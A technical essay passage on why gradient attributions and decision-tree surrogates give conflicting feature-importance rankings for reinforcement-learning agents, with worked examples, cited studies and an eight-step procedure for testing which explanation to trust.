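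Suppose a delivery robot earns one point for each of 100 steps. At 96 of them, a floor marking tells it which of two equally good lanes to take. At steps 20, 40, 60 and 80 it reaches a road, where a traffic light tells it whether to cross or wait. A wrong choice at a road ends the episode. Replacing one of the two signals with a coin toss has these effects:

| Signal replaced | Actions that change in the recorded states | Average return |
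|---|---|---|
| Floor marking | 48 of 100 | 100 |
| Traffic light | 2 of 100 | 38.75 |

Without the light, half of the episodes end at the first road with 20 points, a quarter end at the second with 40, and one in 16 reaches the last step. Counting changed actions makes the floor marking look 24 times as important as the light, although the marking has no effect on the return.

Tests on recorded states can also miss errors that build up slowly. If a CartPole agent misreads the cart's position and pushes right slightly too often, it can correct each mistake a step later, but over 200 steps the cart may still drift to the end of the track. The drift doesn't show up in these tests because each one starts with the cart where the unimpaired agent left it.

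### Matching actions or matching rewards

Yang and colleagues argue that an explanation should not aim to reproduce the agent's actions when different actions earn the same reward. In one example, a car can avoid an oncoming vehicle by moving left by 0.12 or by 0.15. An explanation that has to reproduce the exact figure will credit inputs that only affect whether the car moves by 0.12 or 0.15.

In their second example, two agents both move right, one to catch a ball and the other to dodge one. Matching the action gives both the same explanation, although they are responding to different balls.

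Yang and colleagues' own method learns a mask that hides parts of the agent's image. The agent acts once on the full image and once on the masked one, and the method tries to minimise the difference between the two rewards, $|r_t - r'_t|$. The method can't differentiate the environment's rules for turning actions into rewards, so it can't train the mask directly with gradients. Instead, it trains a second reinforcement-learning agent to choose the masks.

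The car example is convincing if the question is about performance. The two-ball example is weaker because the agents would act differently in other states, so comparing their actions over enough states would also tell them apart.

Matching rewards also discards information that some people need. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* that policies with equal returns can follow very different strategies. A pedestrian who wants to know which lane the delivery robot will take needs to know about the floor marking.

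### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Instead of choosing between actions and rewards, one can score the inputs separately for each. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, proposed a way to do this, and Beechey and colleagues extended it in 2025. The Shapley value of feature $i$ among $n$ features is

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \not\ni i} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big)$$

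Here $C$ is a set of known features, and $v(C)$ is the value of the quantity to explain when the agent or an observer knows only those features. The framework uses three versions of $v$ for a state $s$:

$$v_{\text{behaviour}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(S,a) \mid S_C = s_C\big]$$

$$v_{\text{outcome}}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[G_t \mid S_t = s\big]$$

$$v_{\text{prediction}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{V}(S) \mid S_C = s_C\big]$$

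The behaviour version averages the probability of action $a$ over the visited states $S$ that share the known feature values. The prediction version averages $\hat V$, an estimate of the return, over the same states. In the outcome version, the agent follows a modified policy $\mu$, which uses the behaviour version's averaged probabilities in state $s$ and the agent's normal policy everywhere else. The outcome version therefore measures how the return changes when the agent has to act in $s$ knowing only some of the feature values.

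A different feature can come first under each of the three versions. Suppose a vehicle reaches one junction per trip and can turn left, turn right or wait. It turns the way a sign points if the traffic light is green, and waits if the light is red. Across trips, the sign points left and right equally often, the light is green three times out of four, and the destination is near or far equally often. These three features are independent. Both turns are equally good. The return is 90 if the destination is near and 50 if it is far, minus 2 for waiting at a red light or 4 for waiting at a green one.

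In one state, the sign points left, the light is green and the destination is far, so the vehicle turns left. The probability of a left turn is 0.375 when no input is known, 0.75 with only the sign, 0.5 with only the light and 1 with both. Revealing the sign first adds 0.375, and revealing it after the light adds 0.5, so the sign's behaviour value is the average, 0.4375. The same calculation gives 0.1875 for the light.

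Seeing the sign doesn't change the return, because both turns earn the same. A vehicle that can't see the light would wait a quarter of the time and lose 4 points each time, so seeing the light raises the return by 1 point on average. Distance matters most for predicting the return, because learning that the destination is far lowers the expected return by 20 points.

| Feature | Behaviour | Outcome | Prediction |
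|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0.4375 | 0 | 0 |
| Light | 0.1875 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Distance | 0 | 0 | −20 |

A tree fitted to this vehicle's actions would show approximately which inputs affect its behaviour, and the gradient of a Q-value would show approximately which inputs affect its predicted return. The tree could rank the sign first and the gradient could rank the distance first without either being wrong, even though only the light affects the actual return in this state.

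Beechey and colleagues give a more extreme case from noughts and crosses. Against a perfect opponent, a perfect agent always draws, so every square has a prediction value of zero. But in a position where the agent must block a winning move, the outcome values are highest for the opponent's two marks.

Even an explanation of the agent's best action can mislead readers about which inputs affect its return. In one state of a small grid world, Beechey and colleagues found that the agent's horizontal position contributed more than its vertical position to the probability of the best move. But the two contributed equally to the return, because knowing only the horizontal position also made the worst move more likely.

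### From one state to the whole episode

An outcome value measures the effect of removing information in one state only. The 2023 paper also defines a global version, which measures the effect of removing it in every state and so includes the effect of repeated mistakes. In another grid world, the global values were 1.43 for the horizontal position and 0.64 for the vertical position.

Beechey and colleagues prove that every feature's signed behaviour and prediction values average to zero over the states the agent visits, because these values measure departures from an average over those same states. Ranking features by their effect on behaviour over many states therefore requires absolute values or a different set of states.

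As with the duplicate sensors, the framework doesn't show which of two correlated inputs a network uses. In one example, a vehicle passes a sign reading "right, 10 miles" and then one reading "left, 2 miles". Either the direction or the distance is enough to identify the turn, so each gets a behaviour value of 0.25, even if the controller uses only the direction. Beechey and colleagues accept this ambiguity rather than evaluate the policy on signs that don't exist, partly because trained networks tend to use every input to some degree.

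The amount of computation required is another obstacle. The largest example with exact values is a 16-square version of Minesweeper with about 175,000 states. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a model to estimate the values in a single pass. It lists continuous states as a remaining challenge, because the method requires the frequency with which the agent visits each state. CartPole and LunarLander both have continuous states.

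### Does a fidelity check rescue the surrogate?

Beechey and colleagues argue that surrogates often fail to represent the original agent faithfully. A more complex surrogate may match the agent better, but it is harder to read. Their method avoids this trade-off by explaining the agent's own policy.

A defender of surrogates can reply that fidelity is measurable, and this reply works well for behaviour if the tree chooses the network's action in every state the network visits. The behaviour formula uses only the actions in visited states, so the tree and the network would have identical Shapley values for behaviour. This doesn't apply to the tree's impurity importances, which also depend on the order of its splits.

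The reply is weaker for outcome values, because calculating them sometimes requires the agent to take a wrong action, which may lead to states that the network never visits in normal play. The tree and the network could respond differently in those states, and a fidelity check on normal play would not detect the difference.

Perfect copies are also rare, and the errors may fall in the states that matter most. Suppose two of the delivery robot's four traffic lights are red. A tree that follows the floor marking and always crosses would match 98 of the robot's 100 actions. But it would give the traffic light no importance and end the episode at the first red light. Running the tree for a whole episode would expose this error.

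### Hiding one input for whole episodes

In *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues compared SHAP importance with return in six control tasks. They trained one agent for each task. One task was a version of LunarLander with continuous engine power. In the other five, from the physics simulator MuJoCo, the agent had to make a simulated robot move forward quickly.

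These agents set several motors at once, so each input has a separate SHAP value for each motor. To get one importance score per input, the researchers averaged the absolute values over 1,000 states, divided by the standard deviation of each motor's actions so that no motor would dominate, and averaged over the motors. They then ran each agent for 100 episodes with one input fixed at its average value. If the scores predict performance, fixing a higher-scoring input should lead to a lower return, so scores and returns should be negatively correlated.

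| Task | Inputs | Correlation | Variation in return explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | −0.91 | 83% |
| LunarLander | 8 | −0.83 | 69% |
| Walker | 17 | −0.69 | 47% |
| Ant | 27 | −0.56 | 31% |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | −0.53 | 28% |
| Hopper | 11 | −0.04 | 0.1% |

So importance scores calculated from actions are often a useful guide to return, but a poor one for choosing between inputs with similar scores. In the harder tasks, hiding some low-ranked inputs reduced return more than hiding higher-ranked ones. Videos of these failures showed robots falling over, such as the ant landing on its back, or leaving the range of positions that the task allows, so an input that rarely changes the action much can still be needed to keep the robot upright.

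Hopper, a one-legged robot, is the clearest exception. Hiding any one of its inputs ruined its performance, and the drop was almost the same for each input, so there was almost no difference for a ranking to predict. Most new Hopper agents trained with one input missing from the start reached returns of around 3,000 or more, compared with 3,660 for the agent with every input, so the original network depended on inputs that a new network could mostly do without.

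An average return can hide large differences between episodes. When the Swimmer agent could no longer sense the angle of its front tip, it either swam very well or stopped completely. It could still sense how fast the tip was turning, but not which side the tip was on, so it had to guess.

Hiding inputs one at a time also misses the effects of hiding them together. Engelhardt and colleagues found that hiding several inputs at once often caused a complete breakdown, even if hiding each one alone did little harm. This could happen if two inputs carry the same information and either is enough. An engineer who removed every sensor that did little harm when hidden alone could therefore end up with an agent that doesn't work.

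The study included neither gradients nor tree surrogates, so it doesn't favour either side.

### Exact effects on survival in a model of sepsis

Estimates from 100 episodes depend partly on chance. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) avoids this by calculating an input's effect instead of sampling it. The agent treats sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a public benchmark built from about 17,000 intensive-care records. The benchmark groups patients' conditions into 716 states. For each state, the agent receives 47 measurements and chooses one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

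The benchmark gives the probability of moving from any state to any other after each treatment. Once a policy fixes the treatment in every state, the survival probability $p(s)$ from each state follows from a set of equations:

$$p(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s)) \, p(s')$$

with $p = 1$ for survival and $p = 0$ for death. A *model checker*, a program that calculates the probabilities of events in such a system, solves these equations. The trained network's survival probability was 87.51%, the highest that any policy can reach in this model. The worst possible policy reaches 63.3%, so removing an input can cost at most about 24 percentage points.

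COOL-MC, the tool in the study, tests the inputs in two ways. The first sets all the network's connections from an input to zero and recalculates the survival probability. The second shuffles the input's values for each state and measures how often the chosen treatment changes. It then labels each state with its most important input, and the model checker calculates how likely a patient is to reach a state with a given label.

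The amount of fluid the patient received in the previous four hours ranked first in both tests. Removing this input reduced survival more than removing any other. It also ranked first for the choice of treatment in 93.4% of states, and every patient reaches at least one such state. Gross suggests that the network may have learned to continue or adjust the previous dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. This would be a serious weakness in a hospital, and it can't be detected from the network's optimal survival probability.

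Other explanations are possible. Doctors may have given more fluid to sicker patients, in which case the previous dose would carry information about the patient's condition. Or, if the network received raw values, a dose in millilitres would vary over a much larger range than most blood measurements, so shuffling it would disturb the network more. Cutting an input's connections is equivalent to setting that input to zero, so the objections to zero masking apply here too.

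The answers are exact only for the modelled environment. The model checker adds no sampling error, but it relies on the benchmark's transition probabilities, which were estimated from patients treated between 2001 and 2012. Grouping those patients into 716 states discards some of the differences between them. A network that has lost an input may also choose treatments that doctors rarely gave to similar patients, and the estimates are likely to be least reliable for those treatments. Gross states that the results should not guide medical practice.

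### Changing the game instead of the input

Another approach is to change the environment and let the agent respond. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) used it in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* to test *saliency maps*, which highlight the pixels an agent seems to respond to. They collected 46 claims about agents that other researchers had based on such maps. Only three came with more direct experimental evidence.

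The researchers then used versions of two Atari games whose state they could edit. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and a gap through the bricks is often highlighted on the saliency map. People had taken this as a sign that the agent aims at gaps. If it does, the highlight should follow the gap when the bricks are moved sideways. Instead, the highlight's strength depended on where the gap was, growing weaker on one side and stronger on the other.

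In Amidar, a maze game, the saliency maps highlighted the score display. The researchers froze the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's reward changed, usually because the agent died early, but the maps stayed much the same. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, depending on the edit. A gradient-based map and two kinds based on altering the image gave similar results.

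The maps correctly showed that the agent used the score, but not how much the return depended on it. In normal play the score rises as the agent progresses through the maze, so the agent could use it to track its place in a familiar sequence. Editing the score separates it from that progress, which isn't possible with recorded games alone.

The correlation is even closer in Pong. The computer-controlled opponent's paddle follows the ball, so their heights have a correlation above 99%. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that agents exploit this correlation. They trained agents on lists of objects and used VIPER to turn the agents' networks into trees. The Pong tree selected moves using the distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball.

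The researchers then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Both the tree-based agents and ordinary agents that play from images fell to the level of random play. Importance maps for the image-based agents had highlighted the player's paddle, the ball and the opponent's paddle, which seem like sensible things to track. The maps correctly included the opponent, but they didn't show that the agents would fail without seeing it.

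This success for trees was partly luck, because the tree could have split on the ball's height instead. The tree provided a good hypothesis, and hiding the opponent tested it. However, the agents had never played against an invisible opponent, which could account for part of the collapse. Delfosse and colleagues therefore added a version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. They think the results of both versions cast doubt on the maps.

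New agents trained without the opponent in their list of objects could play both the normal game and the version with the invisible opponent. As with Hopper, the original agents depended on an input that the task doesn't require.

Changing the environment doesn't always separate the effects of two inputs, though. Two thermometers in the same room will show the same temperature however warm the room gets, so heating it can't reveal which one a controller uses.

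## How should one decide which explanation to trust?

An engineer with two conflicting rankings needs only some of the tests described so far. The right test depends on what the engineer wants to know, and the engineer can easily rule out several causes of conflict before running new episodes or training new agents. The eight-step procedure below leaves most of the demanding work until late.

### 1. State the question

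"Which input matters most?" is too vague to test. It has to become a question that an experiment can answer.

| Question | Suitable method | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| Does the network read this input? | Plain gradient in many states | Change only this input and check whether any output moves |
| What would change this action? | Gradient of the difference between two actions' outputs, for small changes | Make the change and check whether the network picks another action |
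| What rules summarise the policy? | Tree surrogate | Compare the tree's actions with the network's in new episodes, then let the tree play |
| Which sensor can this agent do without? | Either ranking, to suggest candidates | Hide the sensor from the network for whole episodes and measure the return |
| Which sensor can the next agent do without? | Either ranking, to suggest candidates | Train several new agents without the sensor |

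The Hopper robot depended on an input that a new agent could learn to do without, so whether a trained agent depends on a sensor and whether a new agent would need it are separate questions.

### Why an attribution can't replace the test

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Blair Bilodeau and colleagues prove a theorem that shows what goes wrong if the question stays vague. Suppose someone sees a feature's attribution in one state and wants to infer how the network's output would respond if that feature changed by up to $\delta$. The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete, like integrated gradients, and *linear*. (With several baselines, completeness uses their average output.) A method is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

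The first assumption is that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline at least sometimes lies outside the range of changes in question. The second is that the network comes from a family flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Common neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption.

Say the user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. *Specificity* is the guaranteed probability of answering "rises" when it rises, and *sensitivity* is the guaranteed probability of answering "falls" when it falls. For any rule based only on the attribution, the theorem states that

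$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, so no such rule can guarantee more than guessing does.

An example with one input shows why. Let the cart's position be 1 and the baseline 0, and consider three networks whose outputs are all 0 at the baseline and 1 at the current position:

| Output as position increases from 0 | Attribution | Gradient at 1 |
|---|---|---|
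| Rises steadily by 1 per unit | 1 | 1 |
| Rises to 1.5 at the halfway point, then falls by 1 per unit | 1 | −1 |
| Rises to 1 at the halfway point, then stays flat | 1 | 0 |

With a single input, completeness forces the attribution to equal the change in output, which is 1 for all three. But moving the cart slightly further out raises the first output, lowers the second and doesn't change the third. Adding inputs doesn't solve this, because a network could ignore the added inputs, and linearity would then give the same scores as before.

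The theorem covers SHAP values, integrated gradients and, if calculated exactly, GradientSHAP. It doesn't cover the plain gradient, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove always detects whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. SmoothGrad and LIME are also outside the theorem, as is input × gradient, which isn't complete in general. Impurity importance is outside the theorem because it doesn't describe the network's output.

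This result concerns worst-case networks, but the near-random results for SHAP and integrated gradients mentioned earlier suggest that training often doesn't avoid them. In those experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each dataset and found the true answers by moving one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They also prove that, for a simple family of random curves, the sign of a complete and linear attribution gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time.

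The theorem is about single states and local changes. It doesn't show that a ranking averaged over thousands of states is useless, or that integrated gradients account incorrectly for the difference from the baseline. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both of the theorem's requirements, but the inference from their scores to the network's behaviour fails. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem too broadly, as proof that no method can satisfy a few reasonable requirements and that disagreement is therefore unavoidable.

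Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that someone with a specific question should query the model many times. For a CartPole agent, trying 20 values of each of the four inputs in 1,000 states takes 80,000 runs of a small network, which a laptop can do in seconds. Rankings are more useful when there are too many possibilities to try. The basketball agent's 520 inputs form 134,940 pairs, and a ranking can help one choose which to test first.

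### 2. Make the comparison fair

Sarpong and Commey trace many conflicts between attribution methods to five choices: how a method represents an absent feature, what it compares the state with, what path it follows between them, which nearby inputs it samples, and what quantity it passes back through the network. Under their protocol, a disagreement is informative only if the methods' set-ups match. Otherwise, they argue, asking which explanation is correct is usually "ill-posed" because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

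That describes some disputes well, such as how to divide credit when the output is the smaller of two inputs, but it doesn't fit the duplicate-sensor policy. The claim that the network reads $x_3$ is false whatever axioms one prefers, because changing $x_3$ alone would not change the output.

A gradient and an impurity importance can never match on all five choices, but an analyst can match four other things:

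- **Output.** Use the difference between two actions' outputs for the gradient, and fit a second tree to that same difference as well as the usual tree fitted to actions.
- **States.** Use one set of states from the network's own episodes, with equal weights, for both methods. It should cover whole episodes, because an input can matter mostly at the start, as cart position did in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control*.
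- **Units.** Multiply each gradient by the feature's standard deviation.
- **Features.** If the tree has an input that the network lacks, such as the pole urgency that Al-Tamari and Kadour added, either refit the tree without it or compare the pole's inputs as a group.

If the conflict disappears after these changes, one of the mismatches caused it. Making the changes one at a time shows which.

### 3. Check the surrogate by action and by region

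A tree's overall fidelity can be high because the network usually takes the same action. The power-grid tree in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* matched the network's most probable action in 78.3% of test states, but 89.6% of the data fell in a single leaf, which always predicts the same action. If the test states were distributed the same way, the other leaves account for at most 10.4 percentage points of the matches, and always choosing that one action would have matched the network in at least about 68% of states. The tree's importance scores describe only its splits, which would then have added at most about 10 points of fidelity.

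Overall fidelity can hide a tree's failure to reproduce a rare action, so one should also calculate, for each action, how often the tree chooses it when the network does. For example, if the network fires the left engine in 5% of LunarLander states, a tree that never fires it could still have 95% fidelity, but the tree's feature importances would give no information about when the network fires that engine.

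Fidelity can also vary by region. Suppose a CartPole tree matches 95% of the network's actions in the middle of the track but only 50% near the ends, where the cart spends 5% of its time. Overall fidelity is still 92.8%. If cart position matters to the network mainly near the ends, the tree's low score for position comes from the states where it copies the network worst.

It also helps to separate states by the gap between the network's scores for its two best actions. Mismatches between the tree and the network are mostly harmless where this gap is tiny, but where it is large they suggest that the tree has missed something.

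### 4. Calculate the same score for the network and the tree

A gradient score for the network and an impurity score for the tree can disagree because the models differ or because the scoring methods differ. To separate these causes, one can calculate SHAP values for both models in the same states, for the same output, with the same background data. If the rankings still differ by more than they vary between repeated calculations with new random samples, the difference comes from the surrogate. If the rankings match, the original disagreement probably came from the scoring methods.

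The treatment of absent features matters here. In the duplicate-sensor policy, where the network reads only $x_1$ and the tree splits only on $x_3$, two versions of SHAP divide the credit as follows:

| Treatment of absent features | Network: $x_1$ / $x_3$ | Tree: $x_1$ / $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in from other states | 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% |
| Use likely values only | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |

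Only the first version can detect a surrogate that uses the wrong input, because the second gives the same scores to any two models that choose the same actions in every visited state.

A TreeSHAP program and the program used for the network may treat absent features differently without the analyst noticing. Running the same general-purpose program on both models avoids this mismatch.

### 5. Change the network's inputs, then play whole episodes

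If the surrogate passes these checks and the rankings still conflict, the analyst should test both rankings on the network, writing down in advance what result each one implies. If one ranking puts position above angle and the other does the reverse, the analyst can replace each input with values from other states and compare how many actions change. The analyst should also change a low-ranked input by a similar number of standard deviations as a control, which many studies lack.

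For questions about performance, the next step is to hide an input for entire episodes. Starting the normal and altered runs from the same initial states reduces the effect of luck. It also helps to change the input in two ways, as Gross did in the sepsis study, because shuffling an input can show in which states it matters.

The two stages can give different answers, as they would for the delivery robot's floor marking and traffic light. Neither result cancels the other.

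### 6. Group inputs that carry the same information

In the duplicate-sensor policy, the gradient and the tree may assign importance to different sensors, but both assign all of it to the pair. Comparing the importance of groups of sensors, instead of individual sensors, removes this kind of conflict.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a theoretical reason to score features in groups. It proves that scoring features one at a time fails even for extremely simple functions with a single group of correlated features, while scoring whole groups can succeed. It contrasts this result with Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, which assumes a rich class of models and offers no comparable way to make attributions work.

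To score a group of inputs, one should add their signed scores within each state before taking absolute values. For example, if $f = 3x_1 - 2x_3$ and the two inputs are always equal, their contributions mostly cancel, leaving only $x_1$. Adding the absolute scores would give the pair five times the credit it should get. A shuffling test should likewise keep each pair of values together.

Grouping can't show which of the two sensors the network reads. That still requires changing one sensor alone.

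### 7. Repeat with new trees and new agents

Refitting the tree to different samples of episodes, with the network unchanged, shows how much its ranking of features depends on the sample. Training new agents with different random seeds shows whether the ranking is specific to this agent or holds for agents of this kind in general.

Ten agents are enough to detect a consistent pattern. If chance alone determined the order of two inputs, all ten agents would agree on it only once in 512 experiments. A split of seven to three or wider would occur by chance about a third of the time, so it is weak evidence of a real preference.

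The training method can matter too. Qian and Zhao found that in Ms. Pac-Man, input 12 contributed most to the choices of a PPO agent, inputs 13 and 14 to those of a DQN agent, and input 11 to those of an A2C agent. Without several agents trained by each method, it is hard to tell whether the method or the random seed caused the difference.

If two correlated inputs keep swapping ranks from one agent to the next, the accurate result across all the agents is a tie. Caraker and colleagues provide a template for disclosing this instability.

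### 8. Report what remains unresolved

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions, on the principle that a ranking means little without the assumptions behind it. When a gradient and a tree disagree, a useful report gives the output, states, units and baseline, the tree's fidelity by action and region, and the results of tests on the network. It should also mention any inputs whose relative ranking changed between runs and any question that nobody tested.

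A report might conclude that position has the most influence on the agent's value estimates, that angle determines most of its actions, and that the effect of losing either sensor is unknown. That is more useful than a single ranking with a note that another method produced a different one.

### What would settle the CartPole conflict?

Stieger's gradient ranking put cart position first and pole angle last, while the tree ranking put angle second and position last. The procedure could produce these results:

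| Check | Favours the tree ranking | Favours the gradient ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculate the gradient for the difference between the two actions, with matched states and units | Position falls below both pole inputs | Position stays first |
| Measure fidelity along the track | The tree copies the network equally well everywhere | The tree does much worse near the ends |
| Calculate SHAP values for both models | Position ranks low for both | Position ranks high for the network and low for the tree |
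| Replace one input in recorded states | Replacing the angle changes more actions | Replacing the position changes more actions |
| Hide one input for whole episodes | Return falls more without the angle | Return falls more without the position |
| Shuffle the two pole inputs together, then the two cart inputs | The pole inputs have the larger effect | The cart inputs have the larger effect |
| Examine each agent separately | Position ranks low in most agents | Position ranks first in most agents |

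Equal fidelity along the track would be only weak evidence for the tree's explanation, because the tree could predict the right actions from the wrong inputs. Replacing or hiding inputs is a stronger test because it uses the network itself.

If position fell to last place in the first check, the original gradient ranking might still correctly describe the agents' value estimates. The DQN and PPO agents should also have separate tables. Only the DQN agents failed when Stieger retrained agents without the angle, so the answer may differ between the two.

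Stieger's retraining experiment already favours the tree for choosing the next CartPole agent's sensors, so none of these checks is needed for that choice.

### Adding the two rankings together

The summed ranking did best in Stieger's retraining tests, so it is a reasonable way to choose candidates for removal. Removing an input is safer when both methods score it low than when only one does, because the methods can fail for different reasons.

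The sum is harder to defend as a description of the network, because in the duplicate-sensor policy it could give half the credit to $x_3$, which the network ignores. Averaging reduces random error when several measurements measure the same quantity, so it makes sense to average one score over repeated tree fits or several baselines. That reasoning doesn't justify averaging a correct answer with an incorrect one, or answers to two different questions.

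### Training a network so that its explanations agree

Another proposal is to prevent the conflict during training. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, trained networks to predict accurately while penalising disagreement between two explanation methods. The penalty depends on the correlation between the two methods' scores and between their ranks. A setting $\lambda$ controls the trade-off, and when it is 0 the network is trained for accuracy alone.

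They chose the plain gradient and integrated gradients, partly because training requires differentiable explanations. On California housing data with $\lambda = 0.5$, the share of feature pairs that both methods ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement also rose between methods not used in training, from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME. On electricity price data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

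Consensus training might teach networks to produce matching but meaningless explanations. To test this, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random inputs with no predictive value. On the electricity data, at least one of these inputs appeared among LIME's top five features in 11.8% of cases after ordinary training and 9.1% after consensus training. Random rankings would have included one in over 98% of cases, so the explanations still carried information.

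Consensus training also made the networks more nearly linear. That makes sense, because if the gradient is the same everywhere, the gradient at a point equals the average gradient along a path. But linearity alone doesn't explain the improved agreement, since weight decay made the networks similarly linear and hardly improved agreement.

This approach can't settle a conflict between explanations of an existing agent, because it produces a different network. It also can't directly include an ordinary tree surrogate, because its splits aren't differentiable. The experiments used three datasets with six or seven inputs each, and none involved reinforcement learning. A control agent may need to change its action abruptly, such as by braking when an obstacle comes within 10 metres, and pushing the network toward linearity could make this harder to learn. Schwarzschild and colleagues write that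 better consensus doesn't make a model inherently more interpretable.

### Looking for regions where explanations agree

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's inputs into regions where different explanations match, without changing the model. Herbinger and colleagues define disagreement narrowly, as a difference between two explanations of the same model that comes from how they treat absent features or interactions between features. They prove that if only the treatment of interactions differs, the gap between the two explanations' scores is a weighted sum of interaction effects.

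Their example is the function

$$f = 3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4$$

where $x_1$ averages zero and $x_2$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Learning $x_1$ alone doesn't change the expected output, because its effect could go either way, so one method gives it zero. Another method measures what changes when $x_1$ is the last feature revealed, and gives it $3x_1x_2$. If we look only at cases where $x_2 = 1$, both methods give $3x_1$.

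The inputs $x_3$ and $x_4$ are correlated, so methods that fill in absent features with likely values give $x_4$ some credit because it carries information about $x_3$. Splitting the data by the value of $x_3$ removes that credit.

For an agent, this could help show that position matters near the ends of the track but not in the middle. It doesn't directly address a conflict between a gradient and a tree surrogate, because the surrogate is a second model. It also can't do much about duplicate sensors. If $x_1$ and $x_3$ are always equal, they are equal in every region, so the two treatments of absent features still disagree unless the regions shrink almost to single points.

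Restricting the states also limits what the ranking describes, so a ranking for states near the ends of the track may be correct there but a poor guide to the rest of the episode. Because the method chooses regions to make explanations agree, one should check the agreement on new states.

### What agreement is worth

Two methods can agree and both be misleading. In the one-input example above, SHAP and integrated gradients both give cart position a score of 1, even for the network whose output falls as position increases. They have to agree, because both are complete and use the same baseline. It would be wrong to take their agreement as confirmation that a larger position raises the output.

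Agreement between two methods is better evidence when they could easily have failed in different ways. A gradient comes from the network's internal calculations, while a tree learns only from recorded actions. Units affect only the gradient and correlated inputs distort only the tree, so neither is likely to explain why both methods rank vertical velocity first in LunarLander. Vertical velocity is therefore a good first input to test, though measuring how much the landing depends on it requires running whole episodes.
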